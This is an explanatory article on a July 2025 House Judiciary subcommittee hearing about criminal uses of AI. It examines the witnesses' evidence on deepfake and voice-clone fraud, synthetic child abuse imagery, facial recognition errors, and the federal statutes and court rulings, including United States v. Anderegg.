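# The House Judiciary subcommittee hearing "Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Exploitation: A New Era of Risk" (July 2025)

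## What was the hearing, and who took part?

"Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Exploitation: A New Era of Risk" was a ninety-minute hearing of the U.S. House Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Federal Government Surveillance on July 16, 2025. Members questioned four witnesses about how criminals use artificial intelligence (AI), how the police use it, and what Congress might do about either. Andy Biggs, a Republican from Arizona, chaired the hearing. Lucy McBath, a Democrat from Georgia, was the ranking member, meaning the senior member from the minority party.

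A subcommittee hearing gathers testimony and changes no law. Members invite witnesses to speak under oath, and their testimony goes into a public record that members and their staff can use when they draft bills. This subcommittee's hearings matter somewhat more on crime because the House refers most bills on federal criminal law to the Judiciary Committee. On July 16 the members took no vote and were not working on a particular bill, though a witness mentioned H.R. 1283, a pending bill on AI-generated child abuse images.

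The format left little room for detail. Each witness had submitted a written statement and had five minutes to summarize it aloud. Members then asked questions in five-minute turns. Biggs spent his first turn on what protection a public figure has against a faked video, and ran out of time before reaching child abuse material, which he had hoped to cover. In his last turn, he asked when algorithms will initiate decisions instead of people. With a minute left, he gave three of the four witnesses twenty seconds each to answer.

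The official transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Exploitation* (2025), lists only five of the subcommittee's twelve members as present: Biggs, McBath, and the Republicans Kevin Kiley of California, Laurel Lee of Florida and Brad Knott of North Carolina. Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the senior Democrat on the full Judiciary Committee, also attended and filed a written statement but asked no questions. Knott, a former prosecutor, was pleased to get a second turn so soon but said he "wished more Members would show up because this is important." Republicans took six of the eight turns at questioning, and McBath took the other two. She asked all the questions about facial recognition and state regulation of AI.

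### The witnesses and their interests

Andrew Bowne teaches AI law and policy at George Washington University and has served since 2010 in the Judge Advocate General's Corps, the Air Force's legal branch. He has worked there as a prosecutor and was chief legal counsel to the Air Force's AI Accelerator, a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He appeared in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the Air Force or the Department of Defense. Of the four witnesses, he said the most about gaps in criminal law.

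Zara Perumal is co-founder and chief technology officer of Overwatch Data, a company that uses AI to track cybercrime and fraud, including on the dark web (sites that ordinary browsers and search engines do not reach). She previously worked on security threats at Google. She testified mostly about how criminals learn, get past identity checks, and tailor scams to individuals. When Biggs asked about defamation law, she said she was not very familiar with the legal side.

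Ari Redbord is global head of policy at TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments on blockchains, the public ledgers that record them. He was a federal prosecutor and later a Treasury official working on terrorism and financial intelligence. His written statement, *Testimony of Ari Redbord* (2025), describes TRM's work with law enforcement, financial institutions and national security agencies.

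Cody Venzke is a senior policy counsel at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) who works on surveillance, privacy and technology. The ACLU has gone to court for people misidentified by facial recognition, and it wants police to stop using the technology. ACLU (2025) posted his testimony under a title about the "Threat Posed by Government Use of AI," whereas the hearing's title refers to criminal exploitation.

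Two of the four witnesses came from companies that sell tools against the crimes they described. Such firms probably see more fraud than most academics do, and both witnesses were open about whom they worked for, but their requests to Congress would also benefit their companies. Redbord wanted dedicated funding for training and investigative tools, including blockchain analytics platforms. Perumal wanted it to be easier for companies, especially small ones, to share their technology with the government. Biggs had already used TRM's figure of a 456 percent rise in AI-enabled scams in his opening statement, without naming the company.

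The bigger gap was in the witness list. In its notice of the hearing, also titled *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Exploitation* (2025), the House Judiciary Committee said it would explore "the capabilities and limitations of law enforcement," but nobody testified for a law enforcement agency. Bowne and Redbord could speak from experience prosecuting cases, and Bowne said Air Force investigators were relatively new users of AI tools, but no serving police chief or FBI official was there to say what their agencies can and can't do. No victim testified, and neither did any of the companies that build the leading AI models. Bowne hoped later hearings would include more of the industry.

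Members can partly fill such gaps by submitting written statements for the record, which can come from people who did not testify. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Exploitation* page lists seven documents, five of them from McBath. They include a letter from state attorneys general, a statement from the head of the Copyright Alliance, and a letter from the consumer group Public Citizen (2025), which concerns the responsibility of AI companies. Biggs submitted one article, from The Blaze, about the approach of "artificial superintelligence" and Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's AI company.

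### Terms used at the hearing

Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or code on request. For example, a chatbot can draft an email, including a fraudulent one. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that it falsely appears to show a real person. Voice cloning uses AI to imitate a particular person's voice from a sample of their speech. Bowne told the members that a few seconds of speech are enough, and that cloning a voice takes neither coding skill nor expensive hardware.

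CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material, which federal statutes call child pornography. Synthetic CSAM is CSAM made or altered with AI. It may show an identifiable child, as when a "nudifying" app turns a classmate's ordinary photo into a sexual image, or no real child at all. The law treats these two cases differently, even though the images can look alike. Sextortion is extortion by threatening to release sexual images of the victim. Because generative AI can fabricate the images, someone can be a victim without ever having taken or sent one.

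An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An ordinary chatbot writes a scam message for a person to send, while an agent could in principle find the targets, send the messages and answer the replies. Witnesses and members also spoke of "autonomous" crime, a looser phrase that can cover anything from a program that sends text messages automatically to a system that runs a whole fraud.

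### The two opening statements

Biggs spent most of his opening statement on criminals' use of AI. He briefly covered faked calls from chief executives, scams against the elderly, sextortion, synthetic CSAM and terrorist recruitment. He described a mother in Colorado who heard what sounded like her daughter pleading for help and wired $1,000 to scammers in Mexico. The voice was a clone made from a short clip online. He gave figures for several threats, such as an average cost of $4.9 million per breach for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), but did not cite sources for them aloud.

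He then discussed police use of AI. He said AI can help investigators get through large volumes of data, but agencies need reliable data and human oversight, and they should tell the public what they are using AI for. He also raised civil rights as something Congress would have to balance. In his statement, he proposed no new offense and named no bill.

McBath said that AI is neither good nor bad in itself, and agreed that it can help to defraud people and harm children, but she spent most of her time on police mistakes in using it. She gave the example of Porcha Woodruff, a nursing student who was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for carjacking after a faulty facial recognition match. Detroit has since adopted rules for the technology, which McBath cited in support of local and state regulation. She criticized the recent Republican attempt to bar states from regulating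 AI for ten years, and asked the subcommittee to follow the states' lead.

The two statements hardly conflict on the facts. Biggs accepted that police use of AI needs limits, and McBath accepted that criminals are using it to do serious harm. But Biggs described a long list of crimes and left the remedy open, while McBath wanted guardrails, many of which states and cities had already written, and worried that Congress would take them away.

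### Was it the "first of its kind"?

Toward the end of his opening statement, Biggs said of the hearing, "I think this is the first of its kind." The next day, Broadband Breakfast's *Law Enforcement Must Adapt as Criminals Weaponize AI* (2025) reported that he had noted that Congress had never before held a hearing on the topic. The transcript contains no such remark, and the claim would have been wrong. In his final remarks, Biggs explained that by "first of its kind" he "meant that we are going to have to keep pushing this." That suggests he was referring to the hearings he wanted to follow, not claiming that there had been none before.

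The phrase is not literally true, because Biggs himself had taken part in an obvious predecessor. On July 13, 2021, he was the ranking member when the same subcommittee, then named Crime, Terrorism, and Homeland Security, held the hearing that the official record lists as the House of Representatives' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021). According to The Star's *Facial-recognition tech gets US bipartisan call for more regulation* (2021), he backed the Democratic chair's call for oversight and legislation. The members also heard from Robert Williams, whose story was much like Woodruff's. In *Testimony of Robert Williams* (2021), he described having to explain to his two young daughters why the police had arrested him on the family's front lawn.

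They also heard from Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University who studies policing. In *Written Testimony of Barry Friedman*, Friedman (2021) argued that police should not use facial recognition, except perhaps in controlled experiments, until legislators had set rules for it. He distinguished back-end accountability, where courts deal with misconduct after it happens, from front-end accountability, where the public has a say in the rules beforehand. At the 2025 hearing, McBath put a new statement from him into the record. Half of that hearing dealt with police error, a subject the subcommittee had already examined.

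Criminal use of AI was not new to Congress either. In November 2023 the Senate Special Committee on Aging held a hearing on the subject, published as *Modern Scams* (2024). The first witness was Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer who got a call in which his son's voice, crying, described a car crash and an arrest. A supposed public defender and a supposed courthouse backed up the story, all within two minutes. Schildhorn was close to sending $9,000 through a Bitcoin kiosk when his real son called on video. The Philadelphia police told him they couldn't help because he had lost no money, and the local FBI office declined to get involved. The 2025 hearing would have benefited from similar first-hand evidence about the limits of law enforcement.

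In March 2024 a House Oversight Committee hearing, *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes* (2024), also covered sexual deepfakes and synthetic CSAM. The witnesses included Dorota Mani, whose daughter was a victim at a New Jersey high school, and an executive of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Nancy Mace, the Republican chair, described her bill to make deepfakes of real people a federal crime. Raskin attended that hearing too.

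The most recent precedent was a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing held eight weeks earlier, on May 21, 2025, and published as *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025). Senators opened with AI fraud, cloned voices and the exploitation of children, but the hearing was mainly about the NO FAKES Act, a bill to give people control over AI copies of their voice and likeness. The country singer Martina McBride testified in support of the bill. President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on nonconsensual sexual images, two days before the hearing.

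Biggs may have been right in a narrower sense, since this may well have been the first hearing in the House subcommittee that deals with criminal law to treat AI-enabled crime as a single subject. The 2021 hearing was about one police technology, the Aging Committee's was about scams, and the two deepfake hearings were about faked images and voices. The July 2025 hearing covered fraud, child exploitation, terrorism, money laundering and AI agents, along with police use of AI. It lasted ninety minutes, so most of the crimes got only a few sentences each.

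Biggs predicted that more hearings would follow, and other congressional committees have since held them. The Senate Aging Committee returned to cloned voices on July 29, 2026, when a California woman described falling for an AI-enabled scam, Legis1 reported. On December 2, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on AI-driven cyberattacks, titled *Defend, Detect, Disclose*. Its members showed little urgency about writing new criminal law. White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* reported that they indicated existing legislation might already be enough.

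## How did witnesses say criminals and police use AI, and how good was the evidence?

The witnesses mostly described familiar crimes that AI makes cheaper, more convincing or easier to repeat. In the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, Perumal describes three trends. AI lowers the barriers to entry, because a beginner can ask a chatbot how a fraud works and get help carrying it out. Criminals use it to defeat the checks businesses use to confirm customers' identities. Scammers can also use it to tailor a message, voice or image to one victim.

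In the fake family emergency scam, a caller once had to persuade a grandparent that an unfamiliar voice belonged to a grandchild. Now the caller can use a clone of the grandchild's voice, but the rest of the story (an accident, a hospital, money needed at once) is much the same.

Scammers can also use deepfakes to fake an order from a boss. In Hong Kong in February 2024, an employee of a multinational company joined a video meeting with people who looked and sounded like its executives, and authorized a transfer of millions of dollars. Redbord's written statement says the scammers swapped faces and voices in real time. *AI-enabled Fraud*, an earlier post by his company, TRM Labs, gave the same account with the word "reportedly," which his testimony left out. Redbord offered no evidence that the swaps were live, which matters because a live fake, unlike a prepared recording, can answer an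 unexpected question.

Banks and crypto exchanges worry about fake identity documents because they have to check who is opening an account. Redbord described a service that sells AI-made passports and driver's licenses from 26 countries for as little as $15. Perumal said that if a business asks for a video call, the applicant can swap in a face that matches the document. She added that the harm spreads beyond the deceived business, because the criminal can use the account to hide their identity in the next crime.

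In long-running investment scams, often called pig butchering, a scammer spends weeks or months winning someone's trust before proposing a fake investment. Chatbots can keep up the conversation in the victim's language, and a deepfake can disguise the scammer on a video call. TRM traced cryptocurrency payments from such scams to sellers of deepfake services, which is good evidence that scammers buy these tools but weaker evidence of how much the tools earn them. Redbord attributed losses of at least $60 million to one scam and related schemes, after investigators saw what was probably a deepfake on one video call. How much of that money depended on deepfakes is unknown. Some groups also hire real women to appear on camera, sometimes behind a filter, because victims have begun to distrust fully artificial faces.

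On sextortion, Perumal said both classmates and distant criminals use "nudifying" apps against children, and that the abuse has driven some victims to suicide. Redbord said offenders also trade synthetic child sexual abuse material online and use it for blackmail.

In the best documented case in Redbord's statement, federal prosecutors in Illinois accused executives in Pakistan of using AI to fake recordings of patients giving consent, in a scheme that billed Medicare for $703 million. The executives had not been convicted, but prosecutors would have to prove the charges in court, which was not true of most of the examples at the hearing.

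Bowne traced deepfakes to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes, another tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves by competing with the other. This described early deepfakes well but was somewhat dated by 2025. Many popular image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, instead use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step. The outdated description would matter only if Congress defined deepfakes by the software used to make them rather than by what they falsely show.

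### How much of this crime runs by itself?

Redbord's written statement sorts criminal uses of AI into three phases. In the horizon phase, a use is possible but not yet operational. His example was North Korea automating the laundering of stolen cryptocurrency. In the emerging phase, people direct AI tools to do more than they could alone. He put most AI-enabled fraud and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) in this phase. In the mature phase, AI dominates the crime, but Redbord wrote that no type of crime had fully reached this phase.

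Redbord's spoken testimony was less clear. He said TRM was already seeing "fully autonomous fraud agents" that launched scam campaigns and coordinated money laundering. When Knott asked how far off autonomous crime was, Redbord replied "We are there today," and a few sentences later, "we're not there yet." Bowne also thought autonomous crime had arrived. Perumal agreed but gave more modest examples, such as bots that send scam texts using leaked personal data and agents that are starting to fill out online forms. A bot that sends texts and an agent that runs a whole fraud could both count as autonomous, so the subcommittee could not learn much from these answers.

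Thirteen months later, TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) revised the company's ratings, moving scams to the mature phase, rating hacking and ransomware as emerging, and placing narcotics in the horizon phase. It scored AI adoption across crypto crime at 54 out of 100, up from about 28 in 2024. The score combines how common AI is in a type of crime, how many stages of the crime use it, and how advanced the use is. Where TRM can't measure these directly, its experts make a judgment, so the score is best read as an informed opinion.

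The 2026 report also describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attack that the security company Sysdig disclosed in July 2026. An AI agent broke further into the victim's systems, stole credentials and encrypted files with no person directing the technical work. However, the victim had no reliable way to pay. TRM had still not seen AI used to launder ransom payments on the blockchain, and it found that hackers were laundering stolen funds much as before. Those findings are in tension with Redbord's spoken claim about laundering.

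He also changed his mind, or at least his wording, on whether AI creates new kinds of crime. In 2025 he wrote that it was producing "entirely new categories of criminal threat." By August 2026, he said in The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026) that "AI has not invented new crimes" but had removed the constraints on old ones. The later version better fits the examples given at the hearing.

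### The 456 percent rise

In his written statement, Redbord said that reports of scams involving generative AI on Chainabuse, TRM's website for reporting crypto scams, rose 456 percent between May 2024 and April 2025 compared with the same months a year earlier, after a 78 percent rise the year before. At those rates, 100 reports in the first year would become 178 in the second and about 990 in the third (178 × 5.56).

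At the hearing, Biggs described the 456 percent figure as a rise in reports, though he moved the end date to May 2025. Redbord described it as a rise in AI-enabled "scams," and later in "scam activity." The number of reports can rise much faster than the number of scams, or more slowly, because each report depends on someone knowing about Chainabuse, taking the trouble to use it, and thinking AI was involved. The number of reports also doesn't measure how much money people lost.

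The starting figure of 100 is an illustration, because TRM Labs gave percentages but no counts. A rise of about 456 percent could be from 9 reports to 50 or from 9,000 to 50,000.

Chainabuse itself was also changing. The site launched on May 18, 2022, according to Circle (2022), a crypto company that backed it, and opened with only hundreds of reports, according to RTTNews' *TRM Labs Partners Crypto Industry To Launch Scam Reporting Platform*. The first year in TRM's comparison was therefore roughly the site's first year. In October 2023, TRM Labs (2023) announced that Chainabuse had absorbed a rival reporting site and gained 17 partners, including wallets and apps that let their users report scams. Chainabuse therefore had this wider reach for only about half of the baseline year for the 456 percent, but for all of the following year. Without the counts, nobody outside TRM can work out how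 much the wider reach contributed to the increase, though it seems unlikely to explain a more than fivefold rise alone.

It is also unclear which scams count as AI-enabled. Many victims never learn that a scammer used AI, which would make the count too low. Others may mention AI only because they have heard so much about it. TRM Labs reported in 2026 that mentions of AI in scam reports had grown about 25-fold since 2022, but only around half of the increase came from scams in which AI played a part. The rest came from victims who had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT to look into a scam they had already encountered. TRM doesn't say whether such reports also inflated the 456 percent figure. Even the narrower count, which grew about 13-fold, includes schemes that only use AI as bait, such as fake "AI trading" bots, which a scammer can advertise without using any AI.

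Loss figures can be even less reliable. TRM reported that losses from AI scams rose about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but warned that the first-quarter figure was very small and that much of the increase came from a single report.

Academic work offers a partial check. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, also used Chainabuse data, but they counted crypto scams of every kind: 281,115 reports from January 2021 to October 2023. They modeled the number of reports in each week as

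reports = β₀ + β₁ × (weeks since the start) + β₂ × (0 before ChatGPT's release, 1 after) + β₃ × (weeks since the release) + error

β₁ is the existing trend, β₂ is a sudden jump at the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterward. Before the release, the weekly count of reports had been rising by about 4 each week. The estimated jump was about 722 reports a week, compared with the roughly 950 a week expected from the earlier trend alone. After that, the count rose by about 10 more reports each week than it had before. In a second model, Luu and Samuel controlled for the price of Bitcoin and for the tendency of one week's count to resemble the last. The jump stayed at about 700, but the faster growth was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.26).

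Reports did jump around the end of 2022, but it's doubtful that ChatGPT was the main cause. Scammers presumably needed some time to put it to use, and the model's estimate of ChatGPT's effect would include the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time, such as the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX that same November. The data also start sixteen months before Chainabuse opened to the public. Luu and Samuel advise caution about causes, and because their data end in October 2023, the data can't confirm a rise that TRM measured in 2024 and 2025.

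Fraudsters' messages to one another are another kind of evidence. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) searched fraud discussions on Dread, a dark web forum, for 32 expressions related to AI. The most common were "ChatGPT," with 375 matches, "LLM" (large language model, the technology behind chatbots), with 219, and "deepfake," with 218. The earliest AI matches date from 2018. The 812 matches for those three terms over several years suggest that fraudsters are interested in AI but that it has not taken over fraud, although criminals can use a tool without discussing it.

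### What the FBI's figures add

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report for 2025. The totals below come from HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

| Reported to the FBI in 2025 | AI-related | All | AI share |
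|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | 2.2% |
| Losses | $893 million | $20.877 billion | 4.3% |
| Losses to investment scams | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |

These figures are more useful than the 456 percent figure because they come with a total. AI-related complaints were a small share of all complaints, but their average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average. Investment scams accounted for about 70 percent of the AI-related losses. Older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million, according to AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans.

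The FBI figures share some of Chainabuse's weaknesses. People choose whether to complain, and the FBI counts complaints that refer to AI, whether or not the victim was right that AI was involved. The FBI thinks the true number could be higher. The figures cover only one year, so nobody can use them to measure growth yet.

### Counting synthetic CSAM

Redbord also cited the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse material and works to get it removed. The IWF had found more than 3,500 AI-generated child abuse images on one dark web forum. This is firmer evidence than the 456 percent figure in one respect, because analysts looked at the images. But the count covers only one forum, so it doesn't show how many such images exist, how many people make them, or how fast the number is growing.

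Later IWF figures give a better idea of the trend, although the growth rate depends heavily on whether one counts images and videos or reports. The charity identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024, according to Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Reports containing such material rose much faster, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can contain many images, so the two figures don't conflict.

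The biggest change was in video. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reported that IWF analysts found 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The analysts placed 2,230 of them in the most extreme category under UK law. If the 8,029 includes these videos, the number of still images fell, and the material became more serious even though the total rose by only 14 percent.

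The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) confirmed 312,030 reports of child abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, so the 491 with realistic AI material made up less than 0.2 percent. The IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the share is still small. But a headline on the IWF's page *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* says analysts found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

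British children are also reporting more sexual images of themselves that they believe someone has faked, with 420 reports in the first six months of 2026 compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these reports may involve ordinary photo editing rather than AI.

### The case for giving police more AI

Redbord and Perumal thought investigators would fall behind unless they automated too. Redbord said every federal law enforcement agency already uses tools like TRM's to trace cryptocurrency, but only a handful of their investigators have the expertise. He wanted every agent, including state and local ones, to have the tools and training. He also thought AI could help police map whole criminal networks instead of working case by case, and mentioned a recent civil forfeiture complaint over $225 million linked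 to pig butchering scams. Perumal wanted companies and the government to share information about threats more easily. She said police already hold many scam reports, which AI could search for patterns.

The evidence that these tools work was weaker than the evidence of crime. Redbord, whose company sells them, said they often stop criminal networks "in their tracks," but he gave no case count, error rate or comparison with investigations that didn't use AI. The forfeiture case shows the value of tracing payments on a public ledger, but he didn't explain what AI had added. Lee mentioned Operation Renewed Hope, in which AI helped federal agents identify and rescue abused children, but she gave no figures either.

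An error rate would matter most for Redbord's written proposal to have AI agents alert exchanges and banks to suspicious funds. The alerts could trigger temporary holds while a court process follows. This could stop stolen money before it disappears, but a false alert would lock an innocent person out of their account. His statement also includes sensible principles for police AI, such as having people make the critical decisions and logging every action so that a court can examine how the system reached a result.

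### Facial recognition and the missing standards

Porcha Woodruff's arrest shows what can happen when police trust a software match too much. The software wrongly matched her to a suspect. Detroit officers could see that she was pregnant, which was a strong reason to doubt the match because they were not looking for a pregnant woman, but they arrested her anyway. They held her for 11 hours and searched her phone. The charges were dismissed a month later.

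McBath then said that Detroit police reportedly ran 129 facial recognition searches in 2020, all of them on Black people, and that 95.6 percent of the following year's searches were also on Black people. These figures show that the risk of a mistake falls mostly on Black people, but not how often mistakes happen. To tell how much of the pattern comes from the choice to use the tool, one would also need to know who the suspects were in similar cases where police ran no search.

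McBath asked how this complied with "the Fourth Amendment's equal protection principles," but equal protection comes from the Fourteenth Amendment, while the Fourth limits searches and seizures. Venzke said he knew of no clear court ruling that facial recognition violates equal protection, and that its use may not implicate the Fourth Amendment at all. He therefore saw it as a question for legislators.

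He proposed a moratorium on police use of facial recognition (separate from the moratorium on state AI laws, which he opposed). He argued that the technology is less accurate for some groups of people, especially in poor light or grainy footage, and that it could let the government identify people as they go about their daily lives. He also described a less drastic approach, in which police could not rely on a match alone and would have to guard against bias in lineups. Detroit has moved in that direction. Its 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom the ACLU represented, bars police from arresting someone solely because of a facial recognition result.

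Better procedures might well have spared Woodruff, but Venzke's worry about surveillance would remain even if facial recognition never made a mistake. The hearing also did not establish how often the software makes mistakes. McBath and Venzke both said that it works less well on Black people, but neither gave an error rate for a particular system.

Bowne said the Air Force is supposed to test any AI tool until it can measure the tool's reliability, but that such numbers can be hard to get for people who appear rarely in the data, such as Black men. He had not seen regulators set rigorous standards across the board, and he expected police to adopt the tools anyway to keep up. He suggested that agencies could partly make up for the lack of regulation through procurement, by requiring a company to meet a standard before they buy its product.

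Venzke also warned that combining federal records, such as tax, firearms and travel data, would let AI systems track people's movements and associations. Perumal and Redbord asked for more sharing between companies and the government, mainly of information about threats and suspicious payments. That need not involve combining records in the way Venzke feared, but no member asked the witnesses which kinds of sharing they would accept.

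## Which gaps in federal criminal law did the hearing identify, and have they been closed?

Bowne told the subcommittee that gaps in federal criminal law let people misuse AI "with impunity," though he accepted that existing statutes cover many AI-enabled crimes. Those statutes covered more than the hearing suggested. Voice-clone scams, sexual images of real children and obscene images of imaginary ones were already federal crimes, and a law signed two months earlier had made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes. Two narrower gaps remain: keeping AI-made child abuse images at home when they show no real child, and damaging deepfakes that involve neither sex nor money. The First Amendment makes both hard for Congress to close.

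### Fraud with a cloned voice

The federal wire fraud statute, section 1343 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, carries up to 20 years in prison. A prosecutor has to prove a scheme to get money or property by deception, a false statement that could influence the victim's decision, an intent to defraud, and an electronic transmission across a state or national border that helps carry out the scheme.

The Colorado mother's case, as Biggs described it, fits each element. The callers schemed to get money from her by convincing her that her daughter was in trouble. The cloned voice was the false statement, since the statute covers "sounds" as well as writing, and it was clearly material to her decision to pay. The ransom demand is strong evidence of intent. Her $1,000 wire transfer to Mexico crossed a border. The use of AI makes no legal difference, because someone who imitated the daughter's voice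 without it would have committed the same crime.

Wire fraud doesn't require the victim to lose money either. A federal prosecutor could have charged the callers who nearly fooled Gary Schildhorn, the Philadelphia lawyer, if any of their calls crossed a state line.

In his written statement, Redbord asked Congress to explicitly criminalize "deepfake impersonation fraud." At the hearing, he told Biggs that wire fraud statutes already address these scams, so it isn't clear what the new offense would add. It might clarify whether the aggravated identity theft law covers cloned voices. That law adds a mandatory two years in prison when someone uses another person's "means of identification" in a fraud, and it defines the term to include a "voice print." Whether a cloned voice counts is open to argument, and Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence to the law.

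A new offense would do little to help find and arrest people in Mexico, which is the main obstacle in the Colorado case. Knott asked how American law could deal with AI crime from overseas. Redbord called it a challenge, then talked about keeping innovation in the United States.

### What the law already covered on synthetic CSAM

The section numbers in the House Judiciary Committee's transcript are unreliable here. Bowne's "2252(a)" must be section 2252A, because he was describing H.R. 1283, which amends that section. Venzke said that prosecutors had used "2258(a)" against people who made simulated images of identifiable children, but he probably meant 2252A too, because section 2258A requires online companies to report child abuse material.

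Section 2252A makes it a crime to distribute, receive or possess child pornography. Section 2256(8) defines that term to include three kinds of image:

- images whose production involved a real minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct
- computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real minor engaging in such conduct
- images altered or created so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in it

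A "nudified" photo of a classmate can fall into the third category. But "sexually explicit conduct" includes a lascivious display of the genitals, not all nudity, so some of these pictures may fall outside the definition.

Sexual images that depict no real child are harder to outlaw because of two Supreme Court decisions. In Stanley v. Georgia (1969), the Court held that a state could not punish a man merely for having obscene films in his home, though the government can punish people for selling or sending obscene material. Obscenity is a narrow legal category. The material must appeal to a prurient interest by community standards, show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Court later refused to protect private possession of sexual images of real children, because each image records a child's abuse and demand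 for such images encourages more of it.

In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that appeared to show minors but might not depict real ones. It reasoned that the usual grounds for banning child pornography without proof of obscenity depend on harm to real children. Nobody in that case had challenged the ban on altered images of identifiable children, and the Court did not rule on it.

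Congress responded in 2003 by limiting the computer-generated category to images indistinguishable from real ones and letting defendants avoid conviction under section 2252A by proving that no actual minor was used. It also created section 1466A, which bans obscene images of child sexual abuse, including drawings and computer images, even if the child doesn't exist. Making or distributing them carries five to 20 years in prison, the same range as distributing child pornography.

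| What the image shows | Sharing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| A real child being abused | Crime | Crime |
| An identifiable child, in an altered sexual image | Crime | Crime |
| No real child, obscene | Crime | Crime by statute, but an appeals court has found one such charge unconstitutional |
| No real child, not obscene | Generally protected | Generally protected |

Redbord wrote that many child protection laws "struggle to account for" images without a direct human victim, and asked Congress to define and prohibit synthetic CSAM. But federal law had already banned the worst of this material for 22 years, and prosecutors were using the ban. *The Myth Revisited* (Kinsley, 2026), a study of obscenity prosecutions from 2015 to 2025, found that federal authorities had almost stopped bringing such cases against producers of adult material and now use the obscenity statutes mainly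 alongside child pornography charges.

### United States v. Anderegg

The hardest test of section 1466A so far is the case against Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, which began in October 2023 when Meta reported messages on Instagram. Prosecutors allege that he installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added software that let it depict genitals, and used it to produce realistic sexual images of young children. They say he used "negative prompts" to keep adults out of the pictures and sent some of the results to a minor.

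When the Justice Department announced the charges in 2024, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM." The legal case is less simple, because prosecutors relied on the obscenity statute and concede that they can't link the images to any actual child.

Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with transferring them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit agreed on August 25, 2026. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge John Lee (2026) wrote that he had "some concerns" about where the Supreme Court had drawn the lines, but that his court could not change them.

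The full opinion, reprinted in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), shows that the judges thought *Stanley* left them little choice. The government argued that *Stanley* didn't apply because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The court replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protected only obscene material about adults, but the court read the decision as depending on possession in the home, regardless of what the films showed.

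The government then gave four reasons for banning possession. Offenders could use the images to groom children, looking at them could make abuse seem normal, a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images, and investigators increasingly can't tell real images from generated ones. The Supreme Court had rejected versions of all four in 2002. It had answered the market argument, for instance, by reasoning that if fakes were a perfect substitute, few people would risk prison by abusing real children to make images.

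Better technology has strengthened the fourth argument the most. Investigators may waste time looking for a child who doesn't exist, and someone with real abuse images may claim they are fake. Justice Clarence Thomas warned in 2002 that such claims might one day justify a narrow ban on otherwise lawful images. In a separate opinion, Lee and another of the three judges suggested that such claims may now justify one and asked the Supreme Court for guidance.

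New evidence could also help the government. The 2002 decision left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and child abuse. The Seventh Circuit said the government had only repeated its old arguments, and the judges found the research inconclusive when they looked at some of it themselves.

The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It leaves in place the charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images. Anderegg has not been convicted of anything and can still be tried on those charges. The ruling would not have stopped investigators from catching him, since they found him through messages he had allegedly sent.

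Another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, has upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children. Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* quotes the court's reasoning that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children are real or fictional. The ruling doesn't directly contradict the Anderegg decision, because Stanley protects possession at home, not receipt. In March 2026, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case in Hall and Carpenter's (2026) *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. Calvert's (2026) *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* was still calling on the Court in November 2026 to clarify the law on virtual CSAM.

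### What H.R. 1283 would add

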